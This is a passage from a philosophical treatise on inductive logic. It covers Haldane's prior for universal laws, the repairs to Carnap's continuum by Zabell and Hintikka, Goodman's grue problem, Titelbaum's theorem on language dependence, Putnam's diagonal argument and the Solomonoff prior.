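A flat prior gives probability zero both to a universal law and to the hypothesis that the chance is exactly 0.7, yet nobody objects to the second. We object in the case of a law because we take seriously the possibility that it always holds, and how seriously to take it is a matter of judgement.

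*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) reports a third approach, by Maher. If the population is finite, each observed black raven raises the probability that all ravens are black. This is correct, but the law can still be very improbable, as it was after a hundred black balls had been drawn from a million.

In 1932 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a prior that does better. He gave probability 1/2 to the law and spread the rest evenly over all possible chances. Wagenmakers and colleagues work out the consequences. After n positive instances, the probability of the law is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten, the probability that the next eleven are all positive is 23/24, instead of Laplace's 1/2. The probability that the next instance is an exception falls in proportion to 1/n² instead of 1/n, which Haldane considered more reasonable. A single negative instance reduces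 the law's probability to zero and restores Laplace's rule.

The starting value of 1/2 has a large effect. If the law starts with a probability of 1/100 instead, ten positive instances raise it only to 0.10, and raising it to 0.91 takes about a thousand.

### Three repairs

Haldane assigned the law a positive probability directly. Zabell (1996), in *Confirming universal generalizations*, traced the zero probability of universal laws to one of the axioms, the λ-condition. With three colours, for example, the λ-condition makes the probability that the next thing is blue depend only on the sample size and the number of blue things seen. That probability is therefore the same after ten red things as after five red and five green ones, and c* gives 1/13 in both cases. So a perfectly uniform record cannot count specially against an exception, even though such a record is what makes people believe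 in a law.

The smallest change that removes the difficulty is to suspend the λ-condition as long as everything observed has been of one kind. Until a second kind turns up, the function can give some weight to laws such as "everything is red". After that, the condition applies again, and the proof yields Carnap's formula as before. Zabell showed that this change gives a new continuum that differs from the old one only in being able to confirm laws.

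Suppose that c* gets an initial weight of 1/2 and that each of the laws "everything is red", "everything is green" and "everything is blue" gets 1/6. After ten red things, the probability that everything is red is 22/23, and the probability that the next thing is blue is 1/299, compared with 1/13 under c* alone. If the eleventh thing is green, all three laws are false and the probabilities are again those given by c*.

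Jaakko Hintikka, a Finnish philosopher, had made a broader change in 1966. He first assigned probabilities to hypotheses about which kinds exist, and then applied a Carnapian function to the kinds that each hypothesis allows. With three colours there are seven hypotheses: one colour only (three ways), exactly two colours (three ways), or all three. A second parameter, α (alpha), sets their weights. Each hypothesis gets a weight proportional to the probability, on Carnap's own function, that α individuals would all be of the kinds it allows. If α is 0, the seven hypotheses are equally probable. As α grows, the restrictive hypotheses get less weight, and in the limit the probabilities are the same as Carnap's.

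Hintikka's system can confirm more laws than Zabell's. Suppose things can be red, green or blue, and we have seen five red things and five green ones. With α = 0 and c* applied to the kinds that exist, Hintikka's probability that there are no blue things is 6/7. Under Zabell's repair it is 0, because two kinds have turned up. The same problem affects the standard example of a law, "all ravens are black". A language with "raven" and "black" has four kinds, and the law means that one of them, the non-black ravens, is empty. Once we have seen a black raven and a white swan, Zabell's repaired function gives the law probability 0. He could avoid this by taking only ravens as the individuals, so that the law again means that everything is of one kind.

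Hintikka and Ilkka Niiniluoto later looked for an axiom that would yield such systems. They relaxed the λ-condition so that the next prediction may also depend on how many kinds have not yet appeared. This leaves one free weight for each possible number of existing kinds. In work published in 1978, the Dutch philosopher Theo Kuipers arrived at the same class of functions by letting those weights be chosen directly instead of fixing them with α. The next table gives the number of parameters when all kinds are treated alike. It also gives the probability that everything is red after ten red things, with three colours and c* as the underlying function.

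| System | Free parameters | Added to Carnap's λ | Probability that everything is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnap (1952) | 1 | none | 0 |
| Zabell (1996) | 2 | 1: the weight of the laws | 0.96, if that weight is 1/2 |
| Hintikka (1966) | 2 | 1: α | 0.84 if α = 0, 0.25 if α = 10 |
| Hintikka and Niiniluoto; Kuipers | k | k − 1: the weights for the number of kinds | anything between 0 and 1, depending on the weights |

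Zabell finds the axiom of Hintikka and Niiniluoto very natural but sees no clear reason to stop there. If the number of unseen kinds may affect the prediction, the number of kinds seen exactly once or twice should be able to affect it too, as in the example of the die. Each of these systems corrects a fault in Carnap's. But anyone who wanted a single function now has to justify a value for α or for the weight of the laws, as well as for λ, and the last column shows that the choice still matters after ten observations.

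### Zabell's verdict

Zabell wrote in 1989 that Carnapian programmes "retain an ultimate element of subjectivism", both in choosing a language and in assuming that its kinds are equally probable. He thought logical probability would have been possible if Wittgenstein's early philosophy had succeeded, because there would then have been an ultimate language whose simplest sentences matched the simplest facts one to one.

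The objection that Carnap treats kinds as equally probable applies more to his systems of 1950 and 1952 than to his last one, which allows unequal γ values. But someone has to choose those values, and the attribute space did not determine them without prior judgement.

Zabell prefers de Finetti's answer to the problem of induction, which he considers a profound achievement. People who judge past and future observations to be exchangeable must, to be consistent, expect future frequencies to be close to past ones once they have seen enough observations, almost whatever prior they started with. This explains why it is reasonable for them to learn from experience, but it does not determine a unique probability, and Zabell accepts that probabilities may vary from person to person. The answer would not have satisfied Carnap, who wanted to tell an investor with limited evidence what to do. It also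 depends on judging the observations exchangeable, which a person looking at the settled weather record would have good reason not to do.

The objection about language is harder for Carnap to answer than the one about equal probabilities. Symmetry, the λ-condition and all the repairs apply only after someone has chosen which properties are basic, and none of them helps with that choice.

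## Goodman and the choice of language

In 1946 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that people who choose different basic properties can make opposite predictions from the same evidence, even if they use the same confirmation function. He was criticising Carnap, Carl Hempel, Paul Oppenheim and Olaf Helmer, who had similar theories. Goodman later restated the problem using the invented word "grue", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) calls this version perhaps his most famous contribution to philosophy.

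### Marbles and a ball machine

Goodman's *A Query on Confirmation* (1946) describes a bowl from which we have drawn one marble on each of ninety-nine days, the last of them VE day, when the war in Europe ended. Every marble was red, so we expect the next one to be red. Let "S" apply to a marble if we draw it by VE day and it is red, or if we draw it later and it is not red. All ninety-nine marbles are S as well as red. But if the hundredth marble is S, it is not red, because we draw it after VE day.

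In a language whose only basic property is "red", c* gives the hundredth marble a probability of 100/101, or 0.99, of being red. In a language whose only basic property is S, it gives the marble a probability of 0.99 of being S, and so only 0.01 of being red. Drawing more marbles before VE day widens the disagreement. The probability of red is 0.91 in the first language and 0.09 in the second after nine red marbles, and 0.99 and 0.01 after ninety-nine. By contrast, two people who use different values of λ assign probabilities that get closer as they see more marbles.

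Nobody would expect the hundredth marble to be some other colour. "Red" is projectible, meaning its past instances give reason to expect further ones, but S is not. Goodman asked how to draw this distinction generally and rigorously.

Goodman also considered some simple ways to avoid the problem. Carnap and the others required a language's basic properties to be logically independent, and red and S are not, since any marble we draw by VE day is S exactly when it is red. So no language can have both as basic properties, which prevents a contradiction within one language. But Goodman pointed out that a language with S instead of red is just as admissible. Carnap's idea of width does not help either, because all basic properties have the same width. S also need not mention a date. If the marbles have names from a1 to a100 that indicate no order, S can mean "is red and is not a100, or is not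 red and is a100".

The example explains what was odd about the "contrary" function, on which a red first draw makes a red second draw less likely. Suppose we draw one marble by VE day and one later, and apply the "fast" function to S. It gives a weight of 0.4 to "both are S", 0.1 to each of the two mixed cases and 0.4 to "neither is S". If both marbles are S, only the first is red, so "only the first is red" gets the weight 0.4. Translating the other cases in the same way produces the weights of the contrary function. Someone who uses the contrary function may therefore be learning quickly from experience, but in terms of S.

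Carnap's symmetry requirement can exclude a confirmation function only after we have chosen which properties are basic. Suppose we draw two marbles by VE day and one later, and apply c* to S rather than to "red". The sequence "red, red, not red" has weight 1/4, because all three marbles are S, while "red, not red, red" has weight 1/12. These sequences differ only in their order, so anyone who takes "red" as basic must reject this function as unsymmetrical. By the same reasoning, anyone who takes S as basic must reject the ordinary c*.

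Goodman's other example, which he owed in this form to Hempel, is an unfamiliar machine that tosses up one ball a minute. Every third ball is red and the others are not. After ninety-six tosses, we would be confident that the next three will be non-red, non-red and red. Goodman calculated the probability of this on the theory of Hempel and Oppenheim, which here sets probabilities equal to the observed frequencies. If each toss counts as an individual, the probability is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27, because two thirds of the tosses were non-red and one third were red. But we can also treat each group of three successive tosses as one individual that can have the property "the first two parts are non-red and the last is red". All thirty-two groups have had this property, so the probability that the next one will is 1.

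Goodman noted that Carnap's values would differ somewhat but the difficulty would remain. The next table gives the values under c* and adds a description that distinguishes all eight possible patterns of three tosses.

| Description of the 96 tosses | Following the observed frequency | c* |
|---|---|---|
| 96 tosses, each red or not | 0.148 | 0.146 |
| 32 groups, each with the pattern or without it | 1 | 0.971 |
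| 32 groups, each with one of eight patterns | 1 | 0.825 |

Goodman thought it would be fatal to require that we always include everything we observed, even though the first description may seem to give a poor answer because it leaves out the order of the tosses. Suppose that the ninety-six balls had come out in an irregular order of colours. If we treat the whole run as one individual and its exact order as a property, the observed frequency of that property is 1, so the next ninety-six tosses are certain to repeat it. Under c* the probability is 2/3 if that order is the only basic property, and practically zero if we count every possible order as a kind. Including everything would also mean including the date of each toss, which can never recur.

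Goodman concluded that people select the patterns they project by practical criteria that nobody had yet formulated. He praised the theories as an ingenious apparatus that we could apply "whenever we discover what a projectible or confirmable predicate is". The ball machine supports this conclusion better than the marbles do, because we can dismiss S as a philosopher's trick, whereas the machine's sensible prediction comes from the individuals that look contrived and not from the natural ones.

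### Grue and Carnap's replies

Goodman's best-known version appeared in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain time t, or blue and not examined before t. If t is the start of 2000, a green emerald examined in 1960 is grue, and a green emerald first examined in 2001 is not. Nothing has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined before t has been green, and therefore grue, but "all emeralds are grue" implies that the ones not examined before t are blue.

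Carnap had replied to the earlier examples in 1947, in "On the Application of Inductive Logic". He distinguished purely qualitative properties, such as red, from positional ones, which we can't explain without mentioning a particular individual, place or time. S is positional because its definition mentions VE day, and so is its timeless version, which mentions a100. Carnap proposed to admit only qualitative properties as basic.

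Goodman answered that this distinction depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" apply to things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to explain our word "green" as applying to things that are grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, and "blue" as applying to things that are bleen if examined before t and grue otherwise.

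| Our word | If examined before t | If not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
| green | grue | bleen |
| blue | bleen | grue |

To someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", "green" mentions a time and "grue" does not. Carnap's test was meant to select a vocabulary, but it gives the result he wanted only if we already use his.

People can sort green stones from blue ones by looking, but to sort grue stones from bleen ones they also need to know whether anybody examined the stones before t. A defender of Carnap could object that the two vocabularies are therefore not on a par. This is a real difference in how people use the words, but it depends on how human eyes work, which is an empirical fact, and Carnap wanted the rules of inductive logic to hold whatever the facts are.

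In his last system, Carnap instead required all the basic properties to come from one "modality", meaning one type of property, such as colour, shape, substance or age. Grue combines colour and time, so it cannot be basic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also described grue as mixing a "descriptional" element with a "locational" one, and treated the question of which properties to use as a pragmatic question about choosing a framework. He regarded it as an important problem in applying inductive logic.

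Maher defends the modality rule against critics who suggest that grue and bleen could also count as a modality. He answers that this is not what Carnap meant by the word. Others complain that Carnap never defined it clearly. Carnap agreed that more clarification would be desirable, but Maher thinks Carnap's examples are enough for "readers of good will". He adds that a particular confirmation function can be clear even if "modality" is not, because its definition lists the basic properties.

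Maher also considers the objection that scientific progress may change what the modalities are, so that a logic for judging scientific theories would itself depend on science. He cannot think of a case where this has happened. Colour is still a modality, though people have learned a great deal about it in four centuries. Chemists no longer believe in phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off, but in his view "quantity of phlogiston" is still a modality, with the value zero for every body.

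These answers refute the charge that Carnap had no way to distinguish green from grue, but they do not explain why we should project colours and not colour-time mixtures. Maher's implicit reason is that the system explicates the ordinary concept of probability, and that we ordinarily project green and not grue. He says that the probability of "it is green" may differ from that of "it is grue" and that this is as it should be. His reason is a good one for people who share our habits. But someone who projects grue could construct an equally exact explication of their own concept, and Carnap's rule gives them no reason to prefer ours.

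The ball machine creates another difficulty for the rule. "The first two parts are non-red and the last is red" combines colour with time, so a strict reading of the rule excludes it, and we have to give this pattern a probability of 0.15 for the machine's next three balls. If we instead count sequences of colours as a modality, we need to say why colours at successive times may form a basic property when "green before t and blue after" may not. Carnap's distinction from 1947 would help, because the pattern mentions only the order of the tosses and no particular date. But Goodman had shown that this distinction depends on the vocabulary.

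Fitelson would state degrees of support relative to a chosen function. He compares this to Carnap's early view of deductive logic, on which logicians study what follows from what within a language and leave the choice of language to others. The comparison fails in one important respect, because a valid argument about green emeralds stays valid when translated into a language with "grue" and "bleen", but the choice between these languages can change a degree of confirmation from 0.99 to 0.01.

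### Adding an unrelated property

Because c* sets λ equal to the number of kinds, its values also change when we add an unrelated basic property. After three black balls, c* gives the next ball a probability of 4/5 of being black if "black" is the only basic property. If we add the property "smooth" without learning whether any ball is smooth, there are four kinds, and "black" covers two of them, so the probability falls to (3 + 2)/(3 + 4), or 5/7. Adding more properties lowers it further.

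| Basic properties | Kinds | Probability that the next ball is black, after three black balls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1024 | 0.50 |

The earlier rival to c* that also gave 5/7 after three black balls is c* for a language that includes "smooth". This problem is less serious than Goodman's, because in any of these languages enough black balls will still bring the probability of black close to 1. But science has a large vocabulary, and few people would accept that adding a word for texture should make them less confident about colour.

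In *Logical (Conditional) Probability*, Terrence Fine argued that degrees of confirmation unavoidably depend on irrelevant features of the language, much as measures of complexity depend on the choice of computer. He considered two requirements on a function that also satisfies Carnap's basic axioms. Its values must not change when any of the kinds are swapped, or when further sets of properties are added. Fine claimed to prove that no function meets both requirements.

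Maher showed that this claim is false, because Carnap's continuum with a fixed λ meets both requirements. Setting λ = 2 adds two imaginary observations, however many kinds there are. If the only kinds are "black" and "not black", each gets one. Adding "smooth" makes four kinds, which get half an observation each, so the two black kinds together still have one. After three black balls, the probability that the next is black is 4/5 in both languages.

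Maher does not recommend these functions, however, because he thinks the requirement about swapping kinds is bad. Suppose that the basic properties are "red", "round" and "heavy", and that we have seen a hundred things that were red, round and heavy. We now learn that the next thing is red but not round, and ask whether it is heavy. Neither "red, not round and heavy" nor "red, not round and not heavy" has occurred so far. If we may swap kinds freely, these two kinds must have the same probability, so the probability that the thing is heavy is 1/2, as it would be if we had seen nothing. But most people would think that seeing a hundred heavy red things is some evidence that another red thing is heavy.

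Carnap's Basic System has a fixed λ and puts each type of property in a family of its own, such as the family of colours. According to Maher, Carnap's proposals for combining families ensure that adding a new family doesn't change the other values. Dividing a kind more finely doesn't affect the other kinds either, because their γ values stay the same. Even strange groupings within one modality are harmless, at least if we leave out η, Carnap's measure of similarity. The formula gives "red or blue" the same probability whether we treat it as one kind or as two.

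But γ still depends on how we measure the attribute space, for sizes as well as for colours. Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres, and call a cube small if its edge is shorter than 1 centimetre. Small cubes take up half of the space if we measure size by edge length, but only an eighth if we measure it by volume, because a cube with a 1-centimetre edge has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre and the largest cube has a volume of 8. With λ = 2, the probability that the next cube is small after three small ones is 0.80 on the first measure and 0.65 on the second. After a hundred small cubes, the probabilities are 0.990 and 0.983.

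Length and volume are ordinary quantities, and the modality rule does not determine which to use. So the Basic System removes the dependence on unrelated properties, but it still depends partly on how we represent a property, and this matters most when there is little evidence.

### Titelbaum's theorem

Goodman criticised only the theories of his contemporaries, so a better theory might have escaped his objection. Michael Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, proved a result about every theory of a certain type. He considered the relation that holds when evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and assumed only that the same evidence never favours each of two hypotheses over the other. The relation need not involve numbers or rank every pair of hypotheses.

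He then showed that two further conditions on this relation are incompatible. One is that the relation must be "substantive", meaning that evidence sometimes favours one hypothesis over the other even when every combination of truth and falsity of the evidence and the two hypotheses is possible. The other is that it must treat all predicates alike. In particular, if exchanging some predicates turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the evidence unchanged, the evidence favours neither.

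In the example of the three black balls, the evidence is that a, b and c are black, and the hypotheses are that d is black and that d is smooth. With "black" and "smooth" as the basic properties, c* gives the first hypothesis a probability of 5/7 and the second 1/2, so the evidence favours the first. Exchanging "black" and "smooth" would change the evidence as well as the hypotheses, so the condition about predicates does not apply yet.

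We can now treat the four balls together as one individual, as Goodman did with the machine's groups of three tosses. This individual has eight basic properties: "its first ball is black", "its first ball is smooth", and so on up to "its fourth ball is smooth". The new language can express everything the old one could. But if we exchange "its fourth ball is black" and "its fourth ball is smooth", the hypotheses change places and the evidence stays the same. A theory that treats predicates alike therefore cannot favour either hypothesis. In this language c* itself gives both a probability of 1/2, since there is no other individual to learn from.

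Titelbaum proved that such a language exists for any evidence and any two hypotheses without logical connections between them. The new language can express at least as much as the original, so it leaves out no relevant structure. Titelbaum sorts the original state-descriptions by whether the evidence and each hypothesis are true in them. He then pairs the state-descriptions that favour one hypothesis with those that favour the other, which requires equally many of each. Where the numbers differ, we can divide some state-descriptions by adding an unrelated property, such as whether an object's mass in grams has a 3 in the first decimal place. Titelbaum assumes that there will always be another such property, which is hard to deny. Finally, he assigns new predicates so that exchanging some of them swaps the paired state-descriptions.

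It follows that a relation of support that goes beyond entailment must favor some properties over others before any evidence comes in. Carnap's weights show why. On the fast function, "both balls are red" has four times the weight of "only the first is red", and it still does after we see that the first ball is red. The evidence rules out some state-descriptions, but any ranking of those that remain was already in the weights.

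One response is that some properties really are special. The philosopher David Lewis held that there are "natural" properties, which have a distinctive place in the laws of nature, and green might be closer to these than grue is. Titelbaum does not deny this, but he asks how anyone could find out which properties are natural. Observations do not entail the answer, so we would have to judge which list of natural properties our evidence favours, and we need the list to make that judgement. The theorem applies to any method, however subtle, that takes evidence and two hypotheses and returns a verdict, so any such method must already treat some properties as special.

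Perhaps we could start with a rough list of predicates and some rough opinions about evidence, and adjust both until they agree. If people who start with different lists end with different ones, the result depends on where they began. If everyone ends with the same list, including someone who started with "grue" in place of "green", the method itself must treat green and grue differently.

Titelbaum's result rules out claim (c), that rationality picks out one confirmation function whatever language we use, if the requirements of rationality are purely formal, because a formal requirement applies in the same way to "green" and "grue". It does not rule out a function like Maher's, which assigns probabilities to propositions and therefore gives the same value in every language that expresses them. Maher's function violates the condition about treating predicates alike, because it gives colours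 a special status that mixtures of colour and time lack. Anyone who defends (c) with such a function has to show that rationality itself requires giving colours this status, and that we can know this without evidence.

Titelbaum finds it implausible that anyone can know such a thing, though he does not prove it impossible. He points out that intuitions about which properties go together have often been wrong or have changed. For centuries, physicists who followed Aristotle held that lifeless things naturally move in straight lines below the moon and in circles in the heavens, which looks as disjointed as grue. "Odourless" may once have seemed a natural property, but the chemicals that humans can smell have almost nothing else in common. Some properties that depend on time are also clearly projectible. Titelbaum lived in three places as a graduate student, so "at home" meant different locations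 at different times, yet one could reliably predict that he would be at home at the end of the day.

Someone might instead accept that there are facts about what evidence favours, but hold that nobody can tell what they are. Titelbaum objects with the example of a chemist in the 1780s whose evidence is neutral between the phlogiston theory and the new theory of oxygen. On this view, her predictions in terms of oxygen would be justified because oxygen is in fact a natural kind. She could imagine a series of experiments, predict the results that the oxygen theory implies, and take these predictions as support for the theory without doing any experiments. Philosophers who accept facts of this kind elsewhere may not be troubled by the example. But inaccessible facts would be useless for Carnap's purpose of guiding investors and scientists.

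Titelbaum himself thinks that evidence favours a hypothesis only relative to some further fact about the person, such as their language, upbringing or prior. This gives up (c). For green and grue the loss matters little in practice, since all people seem to project green. It matters more when people disagree about vocabulary. In the 1780s "phlogiston" was the older and better-established word, and chemists deciding whether to build their theories on it or on a newer term could not settle the question by common usage.

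## Putnam's diagonal argument and the universal prior

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no confirmation function can do everything we should want of it. His argument applies even if everyone agrees on which properties are basic, which would remove Goodman's problem and let us look for the one function that suits the agreed language. Putnam had earlier discussed, in *A Definition of Degree of Confirmation for Very Rich Languages*, the common complaint that Carnap defined degree of confirmation only for greatly oversimplified languages. The 1963 objection does not depend on the richness of the language, since it arises with a single property.

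### Two conditions that conflict

Putnam placed the individuals in a fixed order and asked which of them have a property G. A pattern is computable if a computer program could work out, for every position, whether the individual there is G. "All are G" is a computable pattern, and so is "the individuals at prime-numbered positions are G and the others are not".

Putnam set two conditions for a confirmation function. The learning condition requires that, if a computable pattern is true, the function must, after enough instances, give the next instance a probability above 1/2 and keep it above 1/2 from then on. Putnam argued that scientists using their actual methods would eventually detect any such pattern, so a function that reconstructs their reasoning should do so too. The computability condition requires that a program with unlimited time and memory be able to calculate the function's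 values, because otherwise nobody could follow the method.

No function meets both conditions. Given any function that a program can calculate, we can use it to build a sequence. If the function gives a probability above 1/2 to the first individual's being G, we make that individual not-G, and otherwise we make it G. We then add the result to the evidence and apply the same rule to the second individual, and so on. A program can carry out these steps because it can calculate the function, so the sequence is a computable pattern. But the function never gives the actual next item a probability above 1/2, so it fails the learning condition. This is a diagonal argument, and Putnam based his version on a proof by Kurt Gödel.

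Here is the construction for the member of Carnap's continuum with λ = 2 and two kinds, which is also c*.

| Observed so far | Probability of G | Next item | Probability the function gave that item |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | G | 1/2 |
| 1 G | 2/3 | not-G | 1/3 |
| 1 G, 1 not-G | 1/2 | G | 1/2 |
| 2 G, 1 not-G | 3/5 | not-G | 2/5 |
| 2 G, 2 not-G | 1/2 | G | 1/2 |
| 3 G, 2 not-G | 4/7 | not-G | 3/7 |

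The diagonal sequence for c* is G, not-G, G, not-G and so on, a pattern most people would recognise within ten items. After a hundred items, c* still gives the next G a probability of only 1/2. Because c* learns from frequencies, it gives the first ten items together a probability of 1/2772, whereas c†, which doesn't learn, gives them 1/1024. The alternating sequence is also diagonal for every positive finite λ if G starts at 1/2, because whichever kind is ahead in the count always has the higher probability. For c† every step is a tie, so its diagonal sequence is G, G, G and so on.

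c* fails here because it is symmetrical and so ignores the order of the items. The rule that coped with spells of weather repairs this by applying Laplace's formula only to the items that followed an item like the latest one. After twenty alternating items, it correctly gives a probability of 10/11 that the next item is G. But this rule is also computable, so it has its own diagonal sequence, which begins G, G, not-G and then repeats G, G, not-G, not-G for ever. A rule that looked back two items instead of one would learn that sequence, but the construction would then produce another that defeated it. Putnam's argument shows that no series of repairs will end in a computable function that learns everything.

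*Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg 2018) explains that Putnam's own computability condition was weaker than the one above. It required only that, for any true computable pattern, one could calculate a number of further instances after which the next instance has a probability above 1/2. The diagonal construction follows a pattern for that many steps, breaks it, and starts again. Some functions that we can only approximate also meet this weaker condition, so the argument applies to them too.

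In a radio lecture, Putnam described a system of inductive logic as the design for a learning machine and concluded that there cannot be a "cleverest possible" one. For any machine we build, another will do better on at least one computable sequence. The second machine can be simple, because it only has to predict the first machine's diagonal sequence, regardless of the data.

### Carnap's reply

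Carnap correctly answered that the difficulty does not apply to his published systems, because they do not place individuals in any order. But as Sterkenburg points out, Carnap had acknowledged in several places that degree of confirmation would have to take order into account, and he planned a language with numbered positions like Putnam's. Carnap should have agreed that, in such a language, a function that can never learn that position matters is too weak.

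He also denied that a confirmation function needs to learn every computable pattern. He would consider only "laws of finite span", under which what happens at a position depends on a fixed number of positions immediately before it. Strict alternation has a span of one, and the pattern of two Gs followed by two not-Gs has a span of two. The law about prime numbers has no finite span, because it mentions the positions themselves. Carnap wrote that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. Putnam thought that existing methods could establish it and that any adequate reconstruction of them must be able to do the same.

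Carnap's restriction removes the contradiction. For one property there are only four laws of span one: the next individual is always G, never G, like the last one, or unlike the last one. There are sixteen laws of span two and a finite number for every longer span, so a program can list them all, together with every possible start of a sequence. If we give each entry a positive weight, the weighted average of their predictions is a computable function that learns whichever law is true. Its diagonal sequence follows no law of finite span, so it does not count against the function on Carnap's terms. The continuum, however, fails even this weaker test, because it cannot learn alternation, which is a law of span one.

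It is less clear that the restriction to laws of finite span is reasonable. Any sequence that obeys such a law eventually repeats itself, because there are only finitely many possible stretches of a given length, and once a stretch recurs, so does everything after it. The digits of π never do this, yet a person who sees 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 will confidently expect a 5. Carnap could not attribute this confidence to extra evidence, since the value of π is a mathematical truth and holds in every state-description. If he replied that nature obeys only laws of finite span, he would be making a claim about the world, and he wanted the rules of inductive logic to be free of such claims.

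### A method that waits for theories

Putnam thought that a different inductive method, testing the theories that people propose, succeeds where confirmation functions fail. At any time, this method uses the earliest proposed theory that fits all the observations so far.

Suppose people have proposed, in this order, "all are G", "G and not-G alternate" and "two Gs and two not-Gs alternate". After one G, the method predicts using the theory that all are G. If the next item is not-G, it discards that theory and predicts using simple alternation. If simple alternation is true, no observation will contradict it. In general, only finitely many theories come before the true one, and each false one eventually makes a wrong prediction. So if anyone ever proposes the true pattern, the method will eventually use it and never abandon it.

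Putnam took his diagonal argument to show that theories are indispensable for prediction. If Carnap's project succeeded, a computer with all the observations could make the best possible prediction without considering any theory. Putnam found this incredible and remarked that science could then in principle be done by "a moron (or an electronic computer)".

Sterkenburg, building on 1994 work by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, argues that the rival method is in exactly the same position as Carnap's functions. The method works only if somebody supplies the true theory. If the supply of theories counts as part of the method, no program can generate a complete supply. From any computable list of patterns, we could compute a new pattern that differs from the first at position one, from the second at position two, and so on, and so is not on the list. A method with a computable supply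 of theories will therefore miss some computable pattern, and a method with a complete supply is not computable. Putnam knew this, and wrote that if a method's predictions depend only on the observations, then either they will not be computable in practice or "some law will elude the method altogether".

So the rival method escapes the diagonal argument only because its theories come from outside, and a confirmation function can receive theories in the same way. Suppose it gives the same three theories weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. After one G, the probability that the next item is G is 2/3, the total weight of the two theories that predict it. After G, not-G, only simple alternation is left, and it has probability 1. Such a function learns any pattern to which it gives a positive weight. Sterkenburg notes that every confirmation function for such sequences can be written as a weighted average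 of hypotheses, so the functions that Putnam attacked also rely on theories, even if those theories were never listed. Kelly, Juhl and Glymour had asked why Carnap's methods should not have the same outside help as Putnam's.

Sterkenburg's comparison defeats Putnam's claim that theory-testing is superior, but it does not give Carnap what he wanted, a function c(h, e) that depends only on the hypothesis, the evidence and the rules of the language. If the theories come from outside, the probability also depends on which theories somebody has thought of, and this is not part of the evidence about the individuals. A defender of Putnam could add that a scientist can propose a new theory at any time, whereas the weights of a confirmation function are set before the first observation. Adding a theory later requires changing those starting weights.

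### A prior over programs

The remaining option is to keep the learning condition and find out how much of the computability condition must be given up. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff took this course in 1964 without reference to Putnam. According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Solomonoff began from Carnap's 1950 book and stated his aim in Carnap's notation. He wanted to find the degree of confirmation that a long sequence of symbols gives to the hypothesis that a certain symbol comes next. Unlike Carnap, he treated order as part of the evidence, so 00001111 and 10101010 can support different predictions.

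Solomonoff imagined a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program written for any other computer. Suppose we write its program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program then comes up with probability 2^(−length), which is 1/32 for a program of 5 bits and 1/4096 for one of 12 bits. The Solomonoff prior of a sequence is the probability that the machine's output begins with that sequence. To find it, we add up 2^(−length) for every program whose output begins with the sequence, leaving out those that extend a shorter program that already does so. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin gave the definition a rigorous form in 1970.

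Suppose we have seen ten 0s. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares two programs that would print them. One prints 0 for ever, while the other prints ten 0s and then 1s, and is longer because it needs a counter. If the programs are 5 and 12 bits long and we ignore all others, their weights are 1/32 and 1/4096, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 128/129, or about 0.99. The prior gives the simpler continuation a higher probability, and many people have seen this as a precise version of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

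The prior meets the learning condition. Suppose that a program of 20 bits prints the true sequence. The prior probability of any initial segment of that sequence is at least 2^(−20), because the program always contributes its weight. This probability is at most the product of the probabilities that the prior gave to each successive symbol. Each time the actual symbol had a probability of 1/2 or less, the product fell at least by half. This can happen at most 20 times, because the product cannot fall below 2^(−20). By the same reasoning, the actual symbol can have a probability of 0.99 or less at most 1,379 times in the infinite sequence. Under c*, by contrast, each symbol of the alternating sequence has a probability of 1/2 or less, however long the sequence continues.

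The result extends to chance processes. If a computable process generates the symbols with certain probabilities, such as 0.7 for a 1 at every step, the prior's predictions converge to those probabilities with probability 1.

### Why no program can calculate it

Putnam's argument shows that no computable function can learn every computable pattern. The Solomonoff prior is not computable. To calculate the prior of ten 0s, we need to know every program that would print them. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, and no general procedure can determine whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will. We can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and add a program's weight whenever it prints ten 0s. The total rises towards the true value, but we never know how close it is. Mathematicians call a function that we can approximate from below in this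 way semi-computable.

Some programs print ten 0s and then run for ever without printing anything else. They count towards the universal prior of ten 0s but not towards that of either continuation, so the two continuations together have a smaller probability than the sequence they continue. This violates the probability axioms, and Neth observes that de Finetti's betting argument therefore counts against the prior. Rescaling the values makes them add up, but no program can approximate the rescaled prior steadily from below.

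Predictions raise the same difficulty, even without rescaling. A prediction is the prior of the sequence with the new symbol divided by the prior of the sequence without it. As we find more programs, our totals for both priors can only rise, but their ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the current totals are 0.010 and 0.020, so the ratio is 0.5. New programs may raise the totals to 0.011 and 0.040, which lowers the ratio to 0.28, and later to 0.035 and 0.045, which raises it to 0.78.

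Sterkenburg uses a version of Putnam's argument to show that no cleverer procedure could approximate the predictions from below. If one could, we could build a sequence by writing 1s until the approximation shows that the probability of another 1 is above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because "all 1s" is a computable pattern. We would then write a 0, return to writing 1s until the probability of another 1 is again above 1/2, write another 0, and so on. The sequence would be computable, but the prior would give infinitely many of its symbols a probability below 1/2, which contradicts what the 20-bit example showed. A program can still produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right prediction, but without any sign of when it has done so.

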